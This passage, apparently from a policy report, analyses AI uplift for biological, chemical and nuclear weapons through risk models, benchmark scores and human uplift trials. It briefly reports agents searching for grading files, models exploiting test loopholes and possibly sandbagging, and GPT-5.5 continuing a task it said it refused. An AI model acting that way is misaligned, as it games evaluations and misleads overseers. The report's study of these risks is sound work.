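5. the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic;
6. the number of deaths if it does.

In the AI scenario, a model has met both conditions of the threshold, one on making influenza virus and one on attack plans. The table uses the rounded values from Righetti's summary, and arrows show where AI changes them.

| | Biology PhDs | Graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
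| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would not be stopped | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Could do both | 20,100 → 40,200 | 66,000 → 726,000 | 66,000 → 660,000 |
| Would try, per million per year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Chance of an attack per year | 0.60% → 1.21% | 0.20% → 4.36% | 0.07% → 1.32% |

The last row adds up to 0.87% before AI and 6.9% with it. Righetti gives an attack a 20% chance of becoming an epidemic, so the yearly risk of an epidemic rises from 0.17% to 1.4%. The largest share of the risk moves from people with doctorates, who account for about 70% before AI, to graduates, who account for more than 60% with it.

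The third row gives success rates, although the summary labels it as the share who "would still be caught or stopped". A more detailed table lists almost the same figures as success rates. The summary's label would also mean that the authorities stop PhDs twice as often as everyone else, whereas Righetti writes that PhDs should find it easier to avoid suspicion. You can't detect the mistake from the final result before AI, because both readings give 0.17%. With AI, the wrong reading gives 2.4%.

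The 33% figure is uncertain too. The detailed tables give 26%, and the text gives 50%. With 26%, the yearly risk rises from 0.16% to 1.1%, and with 50% it rises from 0.20% to 2.0%.

### Why a simulation gives different numbers

Righetti's own results are 0.15% and 1.05%. He gave each factor a range instead of a single value and ran a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a random value for every factor and multiplies them. He reports the median of 100,000 runs and a 90% range, from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

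Multiplying the rounded values doesn't reproduce the median, partly because some of them lie above the middle of their ranges. For example, Righetti thinks between 5% and 50% of the PhDs could make the virus. The middle of that range is 16% (the geometric mean), but he rounds his central value to 20%. Such differences compound, and the simulated chance of an attack by a PhD is 0.35% a year, compared with 0.60% in the table.

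Adding medians causes an error in the other direction. The simulated figures for the three groups are 0.35%, 0.1% and 0.05%, which add up to 0.5%, but simulating all three together gives about 1%. In many runs, one group draws unusually high values, which is enough to make the total high. The two errors partly cancel, so the close match between 0.17% and 0.15% is partly luck.

| | Before AI (90% range) | With AI (90% range) |
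|---|---|---|
| People able to carry out an attack | 89,000 (23,000–405,000) | 981,000 (206,000–4.87 million) |
| Yearly risk of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02%–1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15%–12.75%) |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
| Reviewers: yearly risk | 0.1% (0.01%–1%) | 0.6% (0.1%–3.3%) |
| Reviewers: expected deaths per year | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

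The ranges before and with AI overlap, but this doesn't mean that AI might make no difference, because someone who thinks that very few people want to cause an epidemic will lower both figures together. The number of able people rises elevenfold but the risk rises only sevenfold, because most of the newly able people belong to groups that Righetti considers less likely to try.

The "expected deaths" are also medians, so they don't reflect how large the epidemics are in the few worst runs. If the results are roughly log-normal (their logarithms form a bell curve), the published ranges imply averages about four times as high, near 8,000 deaths a year without AI and 58,000 with it. By the same reasoning, the best single probability for next year is about 0.35% without AI and 2.6% with it.

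The last two rows of the table come from the review by six experts and five superforecasters, who could change every factor and depart from the model's result if it seemed wrong. Some of them gave 90% ranges for the same factor that did not overlap. The six experts' median risk tripled with AI, from 0.2% to 0.6%, but their median for expected deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000. Each median may come from a different person, so possibly no expert gave both estimates.

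### Which factor matters most

We can see what drives the increase by adding the changes in the AI scenario one at a time.

| Change | Yearly risk of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| None | 0.17% |
| 11% of graduates can make the virus, up from 1% | 0.57% |
| 1% of others can, up from 0.1% | 0.69% |
| 40% of PhDs can, up from 20% | 0.81% |
| Graduates and others become twice as likely to try | 1.38% |

The trial in the threshold would measure only the first of these changes. Righetti added the rest by judgement, reasoning that a model this helpful to graduates would also help other people, and that more people would try if they expected to succeed. The second half of the threshold, satisfactory attack plans, doesn't change the numbers because he assumed that better planning roughly makes up for the lower ability of the people who join the pool.

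Doubling willingness adds 0.57 percentage points because it is counted after the changes in ability. If nobody's ability had changed, it would have added only about 0.05. Righetti found the same interaction when he varied the graduates' figures in his simulation. Expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year when he raised only their laboratory success, to 10%, and below 33,000 when he raised only their willingness, to one in a million. When he raised both, expected deaths exceeded 100,000 a year.

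The laboratory success rate also depends on persistence. Righetti assumes that of the people who put in a month's effort, about a third would continue for three months and 8% for a year. If AI helped only the graduates who lasted a year, and all of them succeeded, the success rate would be 8%. To reach the 11% in his scenario, a model would have to help people who now give up before a year has passed.

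A factor can also matter because we know so little about it. For the PhDs, the top of the 90% range is this many times the bottom:

- 2.5 times for the share who would not be stopped;
- 4 times for the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic;
- 10 times for the number of people, and also for the share who could make the virus;
- 100 times for the share who would try, and also for the number of deaths.

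(These ranges don't simply multiply. The chance of an attack by a PhD would then span a factor of 25,000, but in the simulation it spans about 300, because few runs draw extreme values for every factor at once.)

Natural pandemics provide evidence about the number of deaths, and trials with volunteers can narrow the range for laboratory success, but there is no comparable evidence for willingness. Righetti counted past attackers who might have chosen a contagious virus if they could have made one, which suggests a rate of about 0.01 per million people per year. Comparing such attacks with attempts to assassinate American presidents suggests about 0.1. Some forecasters he surveyed gave rates as high as 100, but he suspects they misread the question.

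Public records also miss plots that the police stop quietly or the plotters abandon. The United States has had about eight known incidents with the poison ricin this century, or one every three years, but some specialists believe that more than ten people a year intend to use it. If a similar gap exists for viruses, the estimate of willingness could be 30 times too low. AI developers don't have better data, though intelligence agencies may.

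### Bunn and Mueller on nuclear terrorism

Nuclear terrorism shows how far two such calculations can diverge. Bunn (2006), in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, supposes that two terrorist groups are capable of it and that each has a 30% chance per year of trying to obtain a bomb or the material for one. That gives 0.6 attempts a year. A group can use outsiders to steal the material, recruit insiders to steal it, buy it on the black market or ask a state for it. Bunn multiplies the probability that a group chooses each route by its chance of success:

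0.2 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.20

He gives the group a 40% chance of turning what it obtained into a working weapon, and a 70% chance of delivering and detonating it. The probability that an attempt leads to an explosion is therefore 0.20 × 0.4 × 0.7, or 5.6%. At 0.6 attempts a year, the yearly risk is 1 − (1 − 0.056)^0.6, or 3.4%, and the ten-year risk is 29%.

The ten-year figure matches the average in Lugar's survey. Bunn attributes the match to chance. It doesn't confirm either number, since he chose his inputs as "one plausible estimate". He shows that halving both the chance of obtaining the material and the chance of building the weapon lowers the ten-year risk to 8%.

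The number of attempts is again hard to observe. Bunn counts three to six known attempts in 15 years, which for two groups means a 10% to 20% chance per group per year. He raises this to 30% to allow for undetected attempts. With the known attempts alone, his formula gives a ten-year risk of 11% to 21%.

The political scientist John Mueller counts 20 obstacles between a terrorist group and a nuclear explosion. Even if the group had a 50% chance of getting past each one, he argues, its chance of getting past all of them would be about one in a million. Bunn's estimate of 5.6% per attempt is more than 50,000 times higher. Spread evenly over 20 obstacles, however, Bunn's estimate implies an 87% chance of getting past each. The disagreement is therefore over whether a typical obstacle stops one group in two or about one in eight, and there are too few known attempts to tell.

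Mueller's method also makes the result depend on the length of the list. Splitting an obstacle in two should leave the total risk unchanged, because each half is easier to get past than the whole. But if an analyst gives every obstacle a 50% chance of being overcome, a longer list always produces a lower risk. Michael Levi, another writer on nuclear terrorism, shows that with a shorter list of ten obstacles and a higher chance of 80% at each, a group succeeds about 11% of the time.

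Downes and Hobbs (2017), in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, report expert estimates of the yearly risk ranging from one in three billion, from Mueller, to more than one in two, from Graham Allison. Neither figure appears to be a yearly risk. Mueller's looks like the chance that a single attempt succeeds, since a one-in-three chance at each of 20 obstacles gives one in 3.5 billion. Allison's seems to cover a decade, since Bunn cites the same book for ten-year estimates, and a one-in-two risk over ten years is about 7% a year. Converting an estimate to a longer period can also show whether it is plausible. When someone claimed a 20% yearly risk of nuclear terrorism, Arms Control Wonk (2007), a blog on nuclear weapons, pointed out that this meant almost 90% over ten years.

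AI would affect the nuclear and biological calculations differently. In Bunn's example, if an AI model's advice raised the chance of building a working weapon from 40% to 100%, the risk per attempt would be 2.5 times as high, but the group would still need the material. AI could also raise the number of capable groups, which the example holds at two. In Righetti's model, the share of graduates who can make the virus rises elevenfold. A calculation for a chemical weapon would leave out the chance of an epidemic, and the number of deaths would depend more on how much the attackers can make and spread.

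### Steps that depend on each other

Multiplying average success rates is correct only if success at one step doesn't make success at the next more or less likely. Suppose that half of all plotters are competent and have a 90% chance of success at each of four steps, and that the other half have a 10% chance. The average success rate at each step is 50%, so multiplying the averages gives 0.5⁴, or about 6%. The true share who finish is about 33%, because the competent half get through all four steps 66% of the time and the others almost never do. Multiplying the averages therefore gives a result that is too low by a factor of about five, even though each average is correct.

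Righetti deals with this by estimating the third factor only for people who have already succeeded in the laboratory. Past plots and similar cases suggested a real-world success rate of about 20% for untrained people, and he raised it because those who can make a virus are presumably more capable than most. He made the adjustment by judgement, which may be why the report contains three different values for it.

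His groups also allow for a link between ability and willingness, since people with doctorates are both the most able and, in his estimate, the most likely to try. Within each group, however, the model treats the two as unrelated. If graduates who want to cause an epidemic are less capable than other graduates, as the record of incompetent terrorists suggests, the model overstates the risk they pose.

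### Attackers who adapt

As JASON pointed out, terrorists adapt to defences. Brown and Cox (2011) argue in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that the method is therefore unsuitable for terrorism in general. Suppose a government ranks five possible attacks by likelihood. An attacker who knows the ranking might choose the third, expecting strong defences against the top two and failure with the bottom two. The ranking would then be wrong because the attacker had used it to choose.

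Brown and Cox also give an example in which the attacker knows nothing about the government's estimates. Attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has a 60% chance, and a successful attack on either target would kill a million people. The government can protect one target heavily, which cuts the deaths there to 100,000, or both lightly, which cuts them to 200,000 at either target. If the attacker chooses B, as a standard analysis predicts, protecting B heavily saves 540,000 lives on average, compared with 480,000 for protecting both lightly.

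Suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work. There is a 60% chance that it would, in which case the attacker goes ahead with B. Otherwise the attacker switches to A. Heavy protection of B still saves 540,000 lives on average, but light protection of both now saves 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000, or 576,000. The government would therefore have been wrong to choose heavy protection of B, even though its estimates of both attacks were correct.

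Brown and Cox add that better information for attackers can reduce the threat. An uninformed attacker always chooses plan B and succeeds 60% of the time. An attacker who can test both plans in advance stays at home if neither would work, so the chance of an attack falls from 100% to 72%. But all of these attacks succeed, so the government faces more deaths despite fewer attacks. An AI model that only helped people recognise bad plans could therefore increase the harm without teaching anyone a new skill.

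A primer from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point objects that attackers can exploit a risk assessment only if they know the analysts' probabilities. This is a fair answer to the example with five attacks, but not to the one with two, where the attacker does not need to know the government's estimates. The primer also argues that the criticism, taken to its conclusion, would mean never estimating probabilities. It recommends Bayesian methods, in which analysts start from an informed guess and revise it as evidence arrives. Game theory can represent an attacker who responds, although the primer warns that such models often assume full information and perfect rationality.

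Brown and Cox had criticised Barry Ezell's use of the method, and Ezell complained that they only repackaged limitations he and his colleagues had already described. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), Brown and Cox reply that asking analysts to imagine what terrorists know "may be worse than useless" when the terrorists know things the analysts don't. They would rather choose defences that work reasonably well whichever attack the enemy prefers.

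Their objection is strongest when attackers have alternatives. It matters more for predicting the benefit of a safeguard than for roughly estimating how much danger a new ability adds. If one company's model refuses to help, an attacker may turn to another company's, and a calculation that holds everything else constant will then overstate the refusal's benefit.

### How much precision the numbers deserve

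Downes and Hobbs call nuclear terrorism a "virtual risk", meaning that nobody can meaningfully put a number on it. They would still use models, but only to find out where experts disagree and what to investigate next. An appendix from Johns Hopkins APL (2024) on the Lugar survey quotes similar advice, from a study of defensive spending, to look for insights "not very sensitive to particular parameter values".

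In Righetti's model, the ratio of the risk with AI to the risk without it is less sensitive to the assumptions than either risk is. If everyone is ten times as willing to attack as he assumes, both risks rise about tenfold and the ratio stays at eight (using the rounded values). The three figures for the share of graduates and others who would not be stopped give ratios from seven to ten. But the ratio depends on how the groups compare. If graduates are a tenth as willing as he assumes and the other groups stay the same, the ratio falls to about four.

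So the model's estimate that the risk is several times higher is better supported than its estimate of 1.05%. But a developer still doesn't know the absolute risk, which may be negligible even after an eightfold increase.

Anyone who calls the risk "low" without giving a number has still guessed how many people would try. A written model at least lets others find mistakes. For example, Bunn calculates that a policy that removes a fifth of the terrorist groups and makes the rest 40% less likely to succeed would cut the ten-year risk from 29% to 9.4%. But he applied the 40% reduction to the yearly risk of 3.4% instead of the 5.6% chance that an attempt succeeds. With the right figure, the ten-year risk falls only to about 15%.

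## Evidence from tests of the model alone

In a calculation like Righetti's, AI raises the risk mainly by increasing the share of people who could make a weapon. Testing an AI model without a human user is the cheapest way to get evidence about that increase. But such a test measures only the model's answers, and a person would still have to ask the right questions, understand the answers and do the work.

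### Five kinds of test

The simplest tests consist of knowledge questions. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, includes 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology and 408 on chemistry. Ho and Berg (2025) write in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that many of them look like science quiz questions. One objection to such tests is that attackers lack equipment and supplies more than knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* argues that automation and outsourcing may make this less of an obstacle, and that some knowledge helps people get around it.

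Troubleshooting questions describe an experiment, and the model has to identify what went wrong or what to do next. For ProtocolQA, researchers altered or removed single steps in published laboratory procedures. The model must then find the correction (*Code World Model Preparedness Report*, 2026). Ho and Berg point out that a real attacker could look up the correct procedure.

Other tests ask for long answers, which graders mark against a list of points that an answer must or must not contain. Expert graders are slow and expensive, so evaluators increasingly use language models instead. Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried this at RAND in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* and concluded that the automatic grader's accuracy needs more study. One difficulty was grading the order of steps, which matters because an answer can contain every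 correct step in an order that doesn't work.

In agent tasks, the model works through a problem on a computer, using software tools and making many attempts at each stage. SecureBio, an American non-profit that develops many of these tests, has agents design pieces of DNA or program a laboratory robot. According to SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, models do best, and beat human experts, on well-documented tasks that are mostly coding. They perform closer to the experts' level on tasks that need biological creativity.

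Finally, in expert red-teaming, specialists talk freely with a model to see whether it will give dangerous help. In April 2026, three biologists at SecureBio, with 36 years of laboratory experience between them, spent about 22 hours with two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Given a set of samples and a research aim, one version proposed experiments that largely matched those in an unpublished study. A multiple-choice test can't detect this kind of ability. But red-teaming depends on the judgement of a few people, and nobody can repeat the same conversations with a later model.

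### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), described in SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, is a set of 322 troubleshooting questions, of which 221 include an image and 101 are text only. To create it, 68 virologists submitted more than 500 questions from their own laboratory experience. Each had at least one year of graduate-level research experience, and the average was almost six. Other experts reviewed and edited every question without knowing who had written it. The organisers then gave the questions to non-experts with web access and dropped those the non-experts could answer. They also excluded questions about general molecular biology and material they considered too hazardous.

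Each question usually lists four to ten statements, and the test-taker has to select all the correct ones and no others. Guessing rarely works, since four statements allow 16 selections and ten allow 1,024.

For the human comparison, SecureBio gave about three dozen virologists questions from the areas where they said they were most competent. According to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), the virologists had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. They averaged 22.1%.

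Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, was the first model to beat the median expert. The table shows later scores on all 322 questions. They come from SecureBio, except the one for Claude Opus 4.5, which comes from *Biological weapons development* on TakeOverBench, a site that tracks dangerous abilities.

| Model | Date | Score | Percentile among the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | 33.6% | 75th |
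| Gemini 2.5 Pro | early 2025 | 37.6% | 81st |
| o3 | April 2025 | 43.8% | 94th |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | late 2025 | 48% | not given |
| GPT-5.5 (pre-release) | April 2026 | 52.0% | 100th |

As of April 2026, the highest score SecureBio had measured for any model was 52.0%. Hindustan Times reported scores of 55% to 61% the following month, but these may be for the text-only questions, which some evaluators report separately.

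SecureBio revised the test in July 2026. The new version has 279 questions, 107 of them text only, so its scores aren't strictly comparable with the older ones. On the text-only part, experts scored 21.1%. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for 13 models whose weights anyone can download. The best, GLM-5.2, scored 56.4%, and Reflection AI's Beam scored 52%. So the best downloadable models now do about as well on these questions as the best commercial models did on the older version a few months earlier.

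The all-or-nothing marking makes the gap between models and experts look larger than it is. Suppose that every question has seven statements and that a test-taker has the same chance of judging each one correctly. A virologist who scores 22% then judges about 81% of the statements correctly, because 0.81⁷ is about 0.22. A model that scores 52% is still clearly better, but it judges about 91% correctly.

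### Why beating experts may not mean practical help

SecureBio removed questions that non-experts could answer with a web search, leaving those for which a search engine is least useful. That was sensible for a test of expertise, but a search would solve many of the problems in a real project. For those problems, a model adds less to what the internet already offers. The VCT therefore can't show how much a model would help over a whole project.

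The conditions also put the experts at a disadvantage. According to SecureBio, a virologist with a failed experiment would normally show the results to colleagues and might think about them for days. SecureBio also notes that each answer key represents the consensus of a few virologists, and suggests that models do well because their training data contain the views of many specialists. If so, the VCT compares one person working alone with something like the average opinion of the field. This gives the model a real advantage over the lone expert, but a well-connected laboratory already has part of it.

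Each question also comes with the relevant facts and a list of possible answers. A beginner may not notice that anything is wrong, or may leave out the detail that explains the failure, and the model can only work with what the user reports. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says in Hindustan Times that people who need a model's help won't know when its advice is bad. SecureBio accepts that asking a detailed troubleshooting question takes some expertise. It replies that manuals, tutorials and the models themselves can take a beginner far enough to get stuck, and that the VCT covers the problems people are most likely to face at that stage.

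Success on one test doesn't guarantee success on another. Among the 13 downloadable models, Beam came first on SecureBio's test of work with human pathogens, tied for third on the VCT, and came eighth on two broader biology tests and eleventh on two agent tasks. In the simpler agent task, which involved DNA design, it passed 82% of its completed attempts and solved all ten problems at least once. Whether a user would benefit from such a model depends on whether they can tell good attempts from bad ones. A program could do that in this task, but Reflection AI cautions that passing its checks does not show that a design would work in a laboratory.

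### When a trend in scores misleads

A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer measure improvement. By June 2025, Ho and Berg considered WMDP and LAB-Bench (the collection that includes ProtocolQA) largely saturated, but not the VCT. These were the three most common public tests. Scores on a saturated test level off even if models keep improving, so a forecaster who extends the curve will underestimate future ability. A model's percentile among experts saturates sooner than its score. GPT-5.5 beat every expert who took the VCT, so later models can't reach a higher percentile even if they score higher.

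The practical maximum may also be well below 100%. SecureBio found a few questions on which models consistently disagreed with the answer key, and some of the keys may be wrong. If a fifth of all the test's keys were wrong (an invented figure), a perfect model would score about 80%. This makes the recent slowdown hard to interpret. The score rose by about ten percentage points in the six months between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3. At that rate it would have reached 64% by April 2026, but it was 52%. Models may really have improved more slowly at virology, or more of the questions they still get wrong may be ambiguous or have faulty answer keys.

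Leaked questions make a forecast too high. If a test appears online, a later model may learn the answers in training, and its score will rise even if it is no better at solving new problems. Suppose a model could solve 45% of the questions without having seen them, but has memorised the answers to a fifth of them. Its score will be 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 45%, or 56%, and a forecaster may mistake the extra 11 points for a year's progress. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, a few participants found questions from two public tests, LAB-Bench and Humanity's Last Exam, posted in full online. SecureBio keeps its questions private, which protects the trend in scores from leaks but makes it harder for outsiders to check the answer keys.

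Agents can also look for answers during the test. Reflection AI found that Beam and another model, Inkling 1T, searched their working environment for files that might reveal how the evaluators would grade them. The models found nothing useful, but they might have in a less careful set-up.

Refusals also make scores harder to compare. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions in SecureBio's human-pathogen test, but did better than GPT-5.5 on the few it answered. Evaluators who count refusals as wrong answers underestimate what a user could get by tricking the model, while those who leave refusals out compare models on different questions. SecureBio's public dashboard, which covers more than three years of models, is therefore a better source for a trend than scores collected from different companies, because SecureBio runs every test in the same way. However, no standard procedure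 fully prevents a model from deliberately scoring below its ability.

### Do the tests overstate the danger?

Sceptics argue that the hard part of making a weapon is the physical work, not getting questions answered. In 2024, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* pointed out that nobody can do harm with biological information until they have made and released something physical. Models have improved greatly since then, but this point doesn't depend on how well they score on tests. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* still calls the gap between AI's computational abilities and laboratory work "a significant constraint".

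The claim that tacit knowledge protects us is harder to assess because the term covers several things. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) uses the sociologist Harry Collins's division of tacit knowledge into weak, somatic and communal kinds. Weak tacit knowledge is what people could write down but usually don't, such as the likely reason a certain experiment keeps failing. Somatic knowledge is skill of the hand and eye, and communal knowledge belongs to a group that works together. The VCT tests mainly the weak kind, and the scores suggest that models have a lot of it. The scores provide little evidence about the other two kinds, which a text-based test can hardly measure.

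In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper for RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments had put too much weight on tacit knowledge and used poor tests, which gave people a false sense of security. Their main example is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complicated chemical syntheses to make a bomb. From this case and earlier efforts to document how to produce viruses, they derive a list of what a technical project needs to succeed. They argue that models can put these elements into words. They then questioned three models from 2024 about producing a live virus and judged the guidance accurate. They conclude that models can already guide a motivated person towards a biological weapon.

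The bomb-maker is good evidence against the view that practical skill always requires a teacher. But he was selected because he succeeded, and we don't know how many people tried something similar and failed. He also made an explosive rather than a biological weapon, and the same group can succeed at chemistry and fail at biology, as Aum Shinrikyo did. The conversations with the models didn't include a beginner who had to follow the advice in a laboratory. Brent and McKelvey show that models can explain much of what sceptics had treated as impossible to explain, but their evidence doesn't settle whether an explanation is enough for a beginner to succeed.

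Ho and Berg take a position between the two sides. They doubt that manual skill matters much more than other obstacles, since virologists don't seem to put it at the centre of their own warnings. But they also consider a high score ambiguous, whereas a low score is good evidence that a model adds little risk. A calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that a model able to help beginners in the laboratory would pass a test 95% of the time, and that a model unable to help would still pass 60% of the time. A forecaster who starts with a 20% probability that a new model can help should change it as follows:

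- if the model passes, to (0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.6), or 28%;
- if it fails, to (0.2 × 0.05) / (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.4), or 3%.

We learn very little from another pass now that nearly every new model passes the tests. They were more useful in 2023, when most models still failed them.

### What developers concluded in 2026

Question tests no longer separate the leading models well, so developers have to rely more on other evidence. Anthropic's June 2026 assessment, *Claude Fable 5*, treats Mythos 5, the company's strongest model, as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons. It concludes that the model falls short of CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, but calls this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also says that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

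Anthropic reached the same verdict on CB-2 for the later Mythos 5.1. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, finds that this verdict rests mostly on red-teaming in which the model showed poor strategic judgement, lacked expert-level ideas and gave badly calibrated advice. The reviewers could find no automated test for the threshold more recent than one from May. Hindustan Times describes similar weaknesses in earlier Anthropic models, which often developed experts' unworkable ideas enthusiastically instead of telling them to try something else.

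These weaknesses matter to a skilled team, which needs help spotting bad ideas. But a verdict based on them depends on a few experts' impressions, and the next model may not have the same fault. Bengio and colleagues add that reliable testing before release has become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests.

Official ratings may also measure something narrower than readers assume. Reflection AI rates Beam's effect on biological and chemical weapons as "Limited", although Beam beat the expert reference score on all four of its biology question tests. The rating compares Beam with other downloadable models, most of which also beat the experts. This is a reasonable way to decide whether one more release matters, but a "Limited" rating doesn't mean the absolute risk is low. If each of ten successive models raised a beginner's chance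 of success by a tenth, each increase might count as small, but together they would multiply the chance by about 2.6.

### Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons

Public tests cover other weapons much less thoroughly. WMDP's 408 chemistry questions are largely saturated, and none of the public tests described above covers radiological or nuclear weapons. The imbalance also appears in the contents list of Anthropic's February 2026 system card, which has one heading for chemical risks and one for radiological and nuclear risks, both on the same page, but lists at least eight separate biology evaluations over the next ten pages.

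Secrecy is one reason outsiders have to trust governments and developers who say that they have tested a model. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that key evidence on attackers, the technical obstacles they face, and biological safety assessments is confidential, and that the danger of biological and chemical weapons often makes testing illegal. For nuclear weapons, the answer key to a serious design test would itself be a state secret.

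Virology scores can't substitute for tests on other types of weapon, because the obstacles differ. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* defines the stages of an attack separately for each type. Its nuclear scenario, for example, includes transport and crossing a border, which troubleshooting questions don't cover. A group with a credible bomb design would still need fissile material, so a high score on a nuclear physics test would change the estimated risk less than the same score in virology. A good public test in chemistry would be more informative than one in nuclear physics, because the materials are easier to get and small groups have already killed people with chemical weapons.

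### Biological design models

A biological design model learns from the sequences or structures of molecules and produces new ones, or predicts how they will behave. AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins. Evaluators can measure how well such a model predicts known results, but they can't ask it why an experiment failed. Someone has to make a new design to find out whether it works.

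Making a dangerous design to see whether it works may be illegal. Hindustan Times reports that a Microsoft team used AI to design 76,000 modified sequences to test DNA suppliers' screening. The team never made any of them to see whether they worked, because others had warned that this might look like weapons development. The test therefore showed a weakness in the screening but not how many of the designs were dangerous.

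Many biological design models get less scrutiny than chatbots. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a warning from researchers at several universities that developers often release biological models without even basic safety assessments. It also reports that in August 2026 a Stanford team announced a synthetic virus designed by generative AI.

Ho and Berg suggest that chatbots mainly spread existing abilities to more people, while design models may make the worst harms worse. In a calculation like Righetti's, a chatbot's score would then mostly affect the estimated number of people able to attack, and a design model's results would mostly affect the estimated number of deaths. This division is becoming less clear because chatbots can now operate design models. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues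 (2026) tested seven agents at RAND and found that the agents could manage the first steps of choosing and running such tools. The researchers recommend further tests of whether agents can produce good designs.

SecureBio tried to test this with GPT-5.5 on nine tasks from a protein design project. The model knew the available tools well but refused so often that SecureBio could draw few conclusions. Sometimes it announced a refusal, offered a harmless alternative, and then continued until it had solved part of the original task. The result also depends on which tools the agent can use. A chatbot that is harmless at release may become more dangerous when another developer publishes a better design model, so evaluators would have to test the chatbot again with that model.

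## Evidence from trials with people

Researchers measure how much a model helps beginners by giving some people a model and others only the internet, then comparing how well they do. They have published only a handful of such trials. People with models have usually done much better at answering questions, sometimes better at writing plans, and little or no better at finishing laboratory work.

### How a trial works

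Active Site ran the largest laboratory trial so far, which Hong, Kleinman and colleagues describe in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Its organisers had to make several decisions that come up in any such trial.

The researchers accepted adults from the Boston area as novices if they had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half studied or worked in a biological field, so they lacked practice but often knew some biology.

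An independent statistician then randomly assigned the 153 participants to two groups. If participants had chosen their own group, keen AI users might all have picked the one with models, and nobody could have separated the effect of the models from the effect of who was in the group.

The comparison group had access to the internet without AI. They could use search engines, textbooks and videos, and could read discussion forums but not post in them. The organisers blocked chatbots and the AI summaries in search results. The other group had the same resources plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

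The proxy task consisted of five laboratory tasks, three of which the organisers treated as the core. The organisers told participants what to achieve but not how, and had them choose their materials from an inventory that included useless items.

The judges did not know who had produced each sample, because two couriers mixed the samples from both groups before handing them over. The participants could not be blinded, since they knew whether they had a chatbot. Some of those without one may have become discouraged, or tried harder to prove a point.

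Finally, the organisers registered the main outcome before the trial began: the share of each group that completed all three core tasks. Without a registered outcome, researchers can pick whichever result looks best. If a trial has 20 independent outcomes and the model affects none of them, there is still a 64% chance that at least one will look significant at the usual 5% level.

### Planning trials of earlier models

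In the first trials, people wrote plans. RAND assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack, some with language models from the summer of 2023 and some with only the internet. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, a study by researchers at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, reports that the difference in the plans' viability was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). If the models had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large 64% of the time. But with only 15 teams, the trial could have detected only a very large effect. The teams also used the models with their normal safeguards and had trouble with refusals.

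OpenAI's trial in early 2024 had 100 participants, half biologists with doctorates and half students. Some used a version of GPT-4 that refused less than the public one. The model raised the experts' accuracy scores by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. People who know more may gain more from the model, but the evidence that the two gains differ is even weaker than the evidence for the gains themselves.

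Anthropic's later trials found a larger effect. Participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, using either the internet alone or the internet and a version of Claude without safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) reports that each group had eight to ten people and that the consultancy Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed list of key steps. For the models released in May 2025, Amazon's researchers cite scores of 2.53 times the internet-only group's with Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. Zhang and colleagues report that such results contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Opus 4 under stricter protections.

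These ratios compare marks, and a plan with twice as many marks isn't necessarily twice as likely to work, because one fatal mistake can ruin an otherwise excellent plan. The groups were also tiny, with nine people in each. At that size, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is at least about 1.4 standard deviations. An effect that large would mean that the average person with a model beat roughly 92% of those without one. The trial could therefore detect a large effect, but its estimate of the size is rough.

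The Future of Life Institute listed no human uplift trial for the other six companies in July 2025. (It presumably counted only recent models, since OpenAI was one of the six.)

### Novices at a computer

The trial by Zhang and colleagues, published in February 2026, involved 57 novices and eight sets of biology problems solvable at a computer. It was in effect two experiments. In one, ten people without a scientific background worked through written questions for two months, alternating between using models and using only the internet. In the other, 47 people who had technical backgrounds and could program mostly did one long coding task each, with or without models.

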